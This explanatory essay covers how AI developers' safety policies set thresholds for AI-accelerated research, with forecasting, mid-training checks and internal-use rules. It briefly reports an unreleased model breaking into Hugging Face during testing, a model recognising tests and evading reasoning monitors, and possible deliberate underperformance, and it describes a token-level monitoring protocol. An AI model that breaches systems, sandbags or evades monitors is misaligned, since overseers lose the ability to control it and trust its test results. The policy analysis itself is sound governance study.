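In early November, a stock-market filing said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and judged that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model had not met it, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic filed the amendment that declared the threshold met. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going.

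Anthropic has therefore met its threshold by its own determination, because the threshold counts expected progress. Whether observed progress would also be enough depends on the baseline. Cotra compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that baseline is the pace in METR's earlier period, counted as 1, the threshold is 2, and an estimate of 1.9 is too close to 2 to tell whether observed progress meets it.

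The policy, however, doubles the faster of two rates, and the other is the rate Anthropic would expect today without significant AI help. If that rate is 1.18, as METR's 80 per cent implies, the threshold rises to about 2.4. Counting all the extra research compute as a separate cause, with AI's share at 44 per cent, would raise the rate without AI to about 1.5 and the threshold to 3. Whether observed progress meets the threshold could therefore depend on whether the extra compute is counted separately, even if everyone agrees on how fast the models are improving.

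### Help that leaves no change to remove

A pilot can measure what an identifiable new method adds by comparing it with the old one, but this comparison leaves out any general help that AI gave the developer. If agents fixed bugs in the training code, cleaned the data and wrote the software that runs the experiments, the results improve for both methods, so those gains cancel out.

These gains can be much larger than the gain from any single AI-suggested change. As an invented example, suppose a developer's methods normally become 3 times as efficient in a year. With agents handling the coding, the staff test far more of their own ideas, and efficiency grows 9-fold through 20 changes worth about 11.6 per cent each. Because the staff proposed all 20, a forecast test for AI-suggested changes would count none of them, even though AI assistance tripled the year's efficiency gain. An assessor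 could find this effect only by comparing the whole year with an estimate of the same year without AI, which METR tried to do at Anthropic.

Such a comparison can't show which change mattered, or whether a particular invention by an AI system helped. An ablation could, for example, measure the effect of each change that staff credited to Mythos Preview in its first weeks.

Some of the evidence for either comparison is hard to recover later, such as who proposed a change, which experiments failed and what staff would have tried without an agent. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. If these evaluators are present during the pilots, they can record how much AI contributed before anyone knows how strong the finished model will be.

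## Deciding what to do with a model that already exists

Suppose the developer in the running example has trained its model, and the after-training test shows a gain of 6.3 times, more than twice the invented limit of three. The developer can no longer cancel the run, but it can use any of six other measures, alone or in combination.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
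| Withhold release | Misuse by outsiders | Use by staff, and the risk of theft |
| Restrict users | Misuse by people the developer hasn't vetted | Misuse by approved users, and use by staff |
| Limit internal research use | Further speed-up of work on the next model | Code, data and ideas the model has already contributed |
| Secure or delete the weights | Theft and, after deletion, all use | Copies stolen earlier, and the knowledge needed to train the model again |
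| Publish a risk analysis | Decisions that nobody outside can check | The risk itself, and any harm before publication |
| Halt successors | A further jump built on this one | The existing model, and progress at other companies |

None of these measures removes the method. Before the run, the developer had only pilot results suggesting that the gain would keep growing. Now it knows that the method works at full scale, so it has more reason to use it again. The method may also leak more easily than the weights, because a description of it could fit in a few pages.

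A developer that deletes a model's weights could train the same model again within weeks. Deletion also destroys evidence, since outside evaluators can no longer repeat tests on the model. Encrypting the weights and cutting off access would achieve much of the same purpose. No threshold in Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy requires deletion.

### Internal use before testing ends

A limit on research use can come too late if staff start using a model while others are still testing it. Suppose testing takes six weeks and the model doubles the pace of research during that time. In those six weeks, the company makes as much progress as it normally would in twelve. It can withdraw the model afterwards, but it keeps the extra six weeks of progress.

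Early use can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

Testing carries a similar risk. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no monitoring was running on the model, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

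OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stricter rules that followed. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the system raises a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers.

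OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, before wider internal use of its Astra model, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). A developer could apply a gain threshold at the same point by keeping a new model out of its research until it has measured the gain. But some of the evidence, such as how much faster staff work with the model, comes only from use. A small group could provide some of that evidence by trying the model on work unrelated to its successor.

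### What Anthropic's policy requires

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all public models, and internal models whose risks from automated research or sabotage significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each model covered, Anthropic must explain the remaining risk and why the benefits justify it.

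Between reports, a shorter deadline applies if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. It must then publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, though staff may already have been using the model before then. In the invented case with six weeks of testing, the analysis could appear more than ten weeks after internal use began, which is enough time for 20 weeks of normal progress at a doubled pace.

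The duty to publish doesn't require the company to stop using the model. The next Risk Report must discuss whether the decision to use it internally still appears reasonable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

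External review is required only when a report covers a model that meets the automated-research threshold and its redactions keep outsiders from judging the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the company's reasoning and its redactions but have no veto.

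Anthropic's November 2026 declaration may not have triggered this duty, because the declaration was based on future models and the duty applies only when the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold.

The policy promises a delay in only two situations, both of which concern models that meet the threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
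- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

These promises don't cover a close race in which a strong competitor has weaker safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers that the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to pausing.

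### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's commitment didn't depend on its competitors. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. That version also set a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress and required safeguards for models that crossed it. If the old rule had still applied in November, finding that a model had crossed this threshold would have required the company to have the safeguards in place or stop.

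Version 3.0 replaced the commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's main reason was that the overall danger depends on all developers. If one company pauses to add safeguards and the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had also found it too rigid to list specific controls for future abilities.

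Mowshowitz objects that the new policy has no gate before deployment and no longer requires Anthropic to stay ready for a pause. The policy also dropped the checkpoints based on effective compute. Anthropic now has to make a strong argument for safety, but it judges the strength of that argument itself, and a company can always convince itself if enough is at stake. Mowshowitz adds that a report every three to six months is slow when new models appear every two months, though the 30-day rule helps.

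Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic sees an advantage in a report that can't block anything, and Mowshowitz agrees that such a report is more likely to be honest and complete. The same applies to gain thresholds. If a measured gain of 3.1 meant giving up the model, staff would have a strong reason to look for an analysis that gave 2.9. But a threshold without consequences wouldn't limit anything. Having outsiders measure the gain would address the risk of a biased analysis while keeping the consequences.

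Anthropic has since amended the policy in ways that answer some of the criticism. In April it added the statement about pausing in other cases and gave the Trust its power to request external review, but it did not restore the commitment to stop.

### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) still includes an explicit halt and sets two levels for an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research.

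| Level | Definition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

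OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced a revision, but its November assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra still used the High and Critical levels.

The second route to Critical resembles a gain threshold, because it concerns the speed of improvement and requires the model to be the cause. OpenAI's example is a generational improvement, like the step from o1 to o3, made in just four weeks. On Anthropic's index, o3 scored 6.5 points above o1, and repeating that gain every four weeks would add about 85 points a year. The two more reliable fits for Claude Mythos Preview gave slopes of about 29 points a year, so progress could meet Anthropic's factor of two and still be far below OpenAI's factor of five.

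OpenAI calls this route a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would have made more than a year's progress at the 2024 pace before meeting the definition. The other route could apply earlier, but it requires deciding what counts as a superhuman research scientist.

The length of the halt is also uncertain. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the framework never defines the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI could therefore end a halt by writing that definition, though the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development. The same critique argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and notes that the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for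 self-improvement.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the lower level, High, for self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that it was the first model at that level the company released externally. Staff had already been using it. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and security and released the model anyway, as the framework allows.

### How the Critical level worked for Astra

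OpenAI has not announced a model at the Critical level for self-improvement, but it has applied the same kind of halt in cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks without human help.

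OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, while other work continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as slowing development until the safeguards were ready. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

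OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, the company began releasing the model to businesses so they could fix vulnerabilities, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports. This was less than four weeks after the first warning. In this case, the threshold led to more security and a narrower release, but not to a long halt.

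Outside experts had already disputed OpenAI's use of the Critical threshold. After the Hugging Face breach, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if such an attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert suggested that the definition might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, so even a real attack did not settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

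### Models that companies held back

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. The company's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it made this decision separately from the policy's thresholds. The restriction kept the model from most outsiders but not from Anthropic's staff.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI continued developing its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and released it within two months of the report.

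Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had found it hard to contain or control such models in internal tests. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If staff use a withheld model for research, the company's progress may speed up while the public sees less of what it is doing.

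These cases show that companies sometimes hold back a finished model, but none of the models was stopped by a gain threshold. The companies and their staff were worried about hacking, misbehaviour and loss of control, not about the size of an improvement that AI had helped produce. The cases are therefore no evidence that a company would hold back a model because a gain was too large.

### Whether a company would stop this late

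One reason for doubt is that a developer gives up more by stopping after training than before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is worth 100 to its developer, that training costs 60, and that using the model would do 300 in harm if it were dangerous. Before training, the project is worth 40, so going ahead makes sense only if the chance of danger is below about 13 per cent. After training, the developer can't get the 60 back, so using the model makes sense if the chance is below about 33 per cent. A rational developer would therefore accept more risk once the model existed. Reluctance to admit that the money was wasted could lead a developer to accept even more.

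Competition adds to the pressure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the country can't pause because China won't. It also quotes Pachocki's view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's policy lets it adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after it confirms that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. It must also check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

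The opposing argument is that people rarely agree to a halt because of a forecast, and that only a real model provides strong enough evidence. OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 support this. The company acted after a model had broken into another organisation and Astra had proved unexpectedly strong in tests. It accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold in August while it trained and tested smaller ones.

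That hold also makes the choice between halting early and halting late less stark. OpenAI used evidence from existing models to delay a run that had not begun, when relatively little would be lost by waiting. An assessor who finds that a finished model has breached a gain threshold could likewise let the developer keep it under restrictions and delay its successor.

However, a finished model provides much clearer evidence of dangerous abilities than of excessive gains. Everyone can see a break-in, but measuring a gain requires a comparison with a model that nobody trained. In the running example, the gap between the new model and one exactly at the limit is within the uncertainty of a single index score. The developer would have to give up a valuable model over a difference that its own staff could reasonably dispute.

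Newer models may make the measurement even harder. According to Mowshowitz's account of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves differently during tests, a low measured gain is a weak reason to let staff use it freely.

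## Checking during training and comparing the result with the forecast

A large training run takes weeks, so an assessor can check the model during the run and may discover a bad forecast while the developer can still stop training. After training, the assessor can compare the finished model with the forecast to judge how far to trust the developer's next forecast.

### Comparing the loss curve with its forecast

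The compute-only scaling law predicts the loss of finished models. A model partway through training has all its parameters but has been trained on only part of its text. To forecast its loss, the developer needs the formula with separate terms for parameters and data. The developer keeps the number of parameters fixed in that formula and increases the amount of data.

The learning rate also complicates the comparison. Developers usually keep it high for most of a run and lower it near the end. Lowering it reduces the loss, so a reading taken midway makes the model look worse than it is. Marin trained a model with 8 billion parameters using several short cooldowns, in which the learning rate falls quickly and then returns to its high level. Each cooldown gives a fair reading, and some of the compute it uses still contributes to training.

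In the running example, suppose the assessor permitted the run because the constant-multiplier forecast predicted a gain of 2.5 times, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.6 to 3.9, but the multiplier keeps growing. The table shows invented losses after a cooldown, assuming that each method's parameter and data exponents are equal.

| Share of run completed | Forecast loss | Lowest loss in the interval | Measured loss | Multiplier so far |
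|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.076 | 2.059 | 2.063 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 2.037 | 2.022 | 2.017 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 2.012 | 1.999 | 1.989 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 1.991 | 1.978 | 1.965 | 6.3 |

At 10 per cent, the loss is still inside the interval, but the multiplier is above the limit of three. It would be at least 3.1 even if the loss reading were off by 0.005, the largest difference between repeated runs. At 25 per cent, the loss is below the interval, but only by 0.005, so the developer could attribute the gap to chance. At the halfway point, the gap has doubled to 0.01.

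The developer should agree on warning and stopping points before the run, when it has less at stake. A natural stopping point is a loss of 1.985, which the old method could reach only with three times the planned compute. The new model reaches that loss 55 per cent of the way through the run.

A developer can also extend the run's own curve to get a second forecast that doesn't depend on the pilots. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* does this for loss on mathematical text and scores each method by its error at the end of the run. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026), signals from the first few passes through the data predicted final accuracy well across 23,788 runs, and most of the predictive power was available after a single pass. But those runs covered only six combinations of model and dataset, so the predictor had many similar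 runs to learn from, whereas a frontier developer has very few. The study recommends using such warnings to support a human operator rather than to control training automatically.

### Which runs to test, and when

Testing a checkpoint's abilities takes longer than reading its loss, so developers reserve detailed tests for runs that may produce a large jump. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance for frontier developers from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists signs of such a run: plans for a major launch, heavy use of compute, new kinds of input or output, or reliance on a significant compute multiplier. Developers can skip the tests for models below a certain amount of compute, unless the models are specialised, for instance in biological sequences.

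The right time to test depends on the risk. Criminals with few resources usually need a public release before they can misuse a model, so tests for that can wait. The Frontier Model Forum recommends looking earlier at autonomy and deception, which can cause problems inside the company or undermine the tests themselves. A model's ability to help with AI research also needs early testing, because it matters as soon as staff start using the model.

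During training, the guidance suggests tracking indicators that take little compute to measure, such as perplexity, or benchmarks that the model won't saturate. Developers may need to investigate immediately if results depart sharply from the pattern of earlier models, or if a score is unexpectedly low, because the test could be faulty or the model could be deliberately underperforming. Some developers have begun to build live dashboards for these indicators, though this isn't yet established practice.

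Automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and closer tests of dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Chips run well below their rated speed, so the example training run would probably take about three months on 10,000 A100s rather than the five weeks implied by that speed. Three two-week pauses for testing would lengthen it by almost half. The developer could avoid most of this delay by reading the loss at every check and pausing only after a warning.

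### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, required the company to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin. Because the margin was larger than the fourfold interval, training could continue while staff ran the tests.

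Checkpoints can seem weaker than the finished model because they lack post-training, so Anthropic promised to fine-tune them before testing. If a checkpoint reached a test's threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights, decide whether to delete them, and change the policy after a detailed post-mortem. Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's abilities before training, but called these forecasts "not hard commitments".

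Suppose the last model tested under Anthropic's rule was the one trained by the old method with 10²⁵ operations. In the running example, the next test would be due about 70 per cent of the way through the run, after the model had passed the invented limit of three. If the multiplier had stayed at 2.5, no fourfold test would have been due during the run.

The three company policies covered in an early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* typically called for tests during training. These tests were demanding, and Anthropic finished one round three days late. It also found that the three-month deadline led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. In October 2024 it extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed sixfold margin, but kept the fourfold trigger.

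Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a stricter check for cases where an existing model needed stronger security that wasn't ready. Anthropic would monitor any new model during pretraining and pause once its capabilities matched the existing model's. If the existing model had been the old method's full-size model, the new run would have paused 24 per cent of the way through. The policy also allowed a cap below fourfold on further training when a model was just under a threshold.

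The February 2026 rewrite ended the fourfold rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies on periodic Risk Reports instead and doesn't require a test at any particular point in a training run. METR's template for less advanced developers still has the fourfold trigger.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

A loss curve doesn't show which ability will come next, so *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether a signal inside the model could predict one. The ability was induction, continuing a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Before transformers learn induction, they form a previous-token head, a component that looks back at the token just before the current one.

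Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15 per cent of training, and its timing predicted almost perfectly which runs would gain induction first. The loss curve predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead. Howe then kept the forecasting rule unchanged and applied it to new runs with either a wider model or a different language. In 19 of 20 runs, induction appeared within the rule's 300-step forecast interval.

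To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The signal raised no false alarms in these runs. But in a language where the previous-token head was useful for another purpose, the signal raised a false alarm in each of the 10 runs where the model could not learn induction. These false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early change in the model's behaviour.

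The models in these experiments had two layers, and Howe used a single consumer graphics card. The head also formed before the ability in public checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters, but those checkpoints can't show how well the signal predicts timing across seeds. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows of a comparable early signal. A frontier developer also has no set of large runs in which the ability can't form, so it couldn't measure the false-alarm rate.

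Changes in training method are a particular problem for a gain threshold. When Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, the delay between signal and ability grew about 2.3 times, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps would have been wrong. The relative timing was steadier, with the signal appearing about 84 per cent of the way to the ability across 80 runs. Howe still advises rechecking the forecast after any change that could affect the timing, which could easily include an AI-suggested training method.

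### Holding successors after a surprise

Marin has already compared filed forecasts with results in public. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. The team filed a forecast loss of 2.252 before training, and the finished model achieved a lower loss. Developers welcome such a result, but underestimating a model's improvement is the worrying kind of error for a gain threshold. A single forecast number also isn't enough to tell whether the result was outside the range that the team should have expected.

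A rule on surprise could have three steps:

1. Before training, the developer files a forecast of the gain with a 90 per cent interval, together with the training recipe and the method of measurement.
2. After training, an independent assessor measures the gain.
3. If the gain is above the interval, the developer may not train a successor until it has explained the difference.

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that, before training a model, companies could tell the public or trusted partners its expected compute and ability and how they will monitor the run. A company that wanted to keep its forecast secret at first could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast file and reveal the contents later.

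In the running example, the filed interval ends at 3.9 and the measured gain is 6.3. The gain exceeds the limit of three, which calls for restrictions on the model itself. It is also a surprise, because it falls outside the interval, and that calls for holding back successors. A surprise can occur even when the gain is within the limit. If the developer had forecast a gain of 1.0 to 1.5 and measured 2.5, the model would comply, but the developer would clearly not understand its method well enough to forecast the next run.

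A good explanation should predict something the developer can check. For example, if the developer thinks the multiplier grows with compute, it can train the 1,000-unit pilot it skipped. If the full run took three months, this pilot would take about nine days on the same chips, so the hold need not be long.

The developer could adopt the new method as its standard one. The baseline in later tests would then use that method too, so a successor trained with it would show no gain. The rule should therefore keep the old baseline until the assessor accepts the explanation.

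Most parts of this rule already exist. Anthropic's first policy combined forecasts, tests during training and a post-mortem after an overshoot. METR's template requires outside approval before each scale-up, and the Frontier Model Forum treats departures from past patterns as a reason to investigate. But no developer is known to hold back successor models because a result exceeded the forecast interval it had filed, so the rule as a whole is hypothetical.

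### What each stage would have cost

The assessor in the running example had several chances to avoid the final result. The costs below are invented and leave out the cooldowns. The checks during training assume that the developer skipped the larger pilot.

| Stage | Compute used, as a share of the planned run | Evidence | Decisions still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pilot sizes, both methods | 2% | Multiplier has risen to 2.5 | Permit, cap or refuse the run, drop the change, or require a larger pilot |
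| Larger pilot | 12% | Multiplier is 4.0 | Permit, cap or refuse the run, or drop the change |
| 10% of the run | 12% | Multiplier is 3.6 | Stop, or continue to the loss limit |
| 25% of the run | 27% | Loss is below the interval | Stop, or continue to the loss limit |
| 55% of the run | 57% | Loss has reached the limit | Stop and keep the strongest model allowed |
| Finished model | 102% | Multiplier is 6.3 | Restrict the model and hold successors |

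The larger pilot and the check at 10 per cent use the same amount of compute. If the run continues, the compute used before the check also helps train the final model, whereas the compute used for the pilot doesn't. The pilot's result is clearer, though, and the developer gets it before committing to the run.

Stopping at 55 per cent of the planned compute wastes very little, because a run designed to end at the same loss would have used 54 per cent. A developer that ignores the checks puts the remaining 45 per cent into a model it may not be allowed to use.

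### Ways around the rule

A developer could avoid surprises by filing a very wide interval. In the running example, an interval of 1.0 to 6.5 would have included the result. If the developer has to prove compliance, this interval fails because its top is above three. If the assessor has to prove a breach, a wide interval makes the run harder to refuse and the result harder to call a surprise. The rule therefore needs a maximum width, for example a top no more than 2.5 times the bottom. A developer that can't meet that limit would have to run a larger pilot.

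A developer gains less from exaggerating its forecast near the limit. A central forecast of 5 with the same relative spread would give an interval of 3.2 to 7.8, which includes 6.3, but the assessor would refuse that run under either burden of proof. Far below the limit, a developer could still forecast 1.8 for a change it expected to be worth 1.2, leaving room for a larger result.

Scoring past forecasts discourages both tactics. A standard score for a 90 per cent interval, applied here to the logarithm of the gain, is

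score = ln(top / bottom) + 20 × ln(result / top)

The second term applies only if the result is above the interval, and a matching penalty applies if it is below. Lower scores are better. With a result of 6.3, the developer's interval of 1.6 to 3.9 scores 10.5, while the interval of 1.0 to 6.5 would have scored 1.9. But if the developer's errors were usually as small as the narrower interval implied, the narrower interval would average about 1.1 over many runs, so routinely filing the wider one would worsen the developer's record.

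Developers finish few frontier runs a year, so building a useful record of forecast accuracy would take a long time. Including smaller runs would help, but a developer can forecast those well and still be wrong about a large one. Even with good forecasts, about one result in 20 would land above the top of a 90 per cent interval by chance, and repeating a run to check whether chance explains the miss is too expensive.

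The filing has to specify a measurement that someone is certain to make and publish. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts with results. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median forecast was 88 per cent and the result was 81 per cent. Forecasts for Cybench were further off, partly because many forecasters doubted that companies would report high hacking scores.

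The developer may also want the measured gain to look small. To guard against this, assessors can use preregistration, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as writing down their questions, scoring and analysis before testing. The Forum warns that flaws in a test often emerge only during use, so preregistration should allow changes but require a record of them. Training plans can also change, as when Marin had to fix an unstable loss partway through training a model with 32 billion parameters. If a developer changes its recipe during a run, it should file a new forecast and remain accountable for the old one. Otherwise, it could make a small change to avoid having a result counted as a surprise.

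### Ability added after the comparison

Comparing pretraining loss with the forecast doesn't capture gains from post-training, so it wouldn't reveal a surprise that came from reinforcement learning. To cover those gains, the developer could file a second forecast, for the finished model's index score, once the raw model exists and the developer can fit curves to early reinforcement learning. But an index score is a much coarser measure than loss. By the rough conversion from compute to the public ECI, the top of the filed interval is about 5.5 points above the old method's model, and the measured gain over that model is about 7.4 points. The difference is only about 1.9 points, so if each score had an error of 3 points (an invented figure), a surprise that is clear in the loss could easily go undetected in the index.

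Later tools can also make the comparison out of date. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that rules focused on the model become less effective as more progress comes from "non-model gains", improvements that don't depend on a better base model. Suppose a model's gain is 2.5, as forecast, and six months later a new scaffold adds 6 index points. By the same conversion, those points are equivalent to using about 4.5 times as much compute. With the scaffold, the model would then perform like one trained by the old method with about 11 times as much compute.

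Whether this counts as a larger gain depends on the baseline. If the scaffold would have helped the old method's model equally, the difference between the methods is still 2.5. If an AI system wrote the scaffold, the rule may need to count its contribution as well. Without a full-size model trained by the old method, the assessor could test the scaffold's benefit to that method only on an earlier, smaller model.
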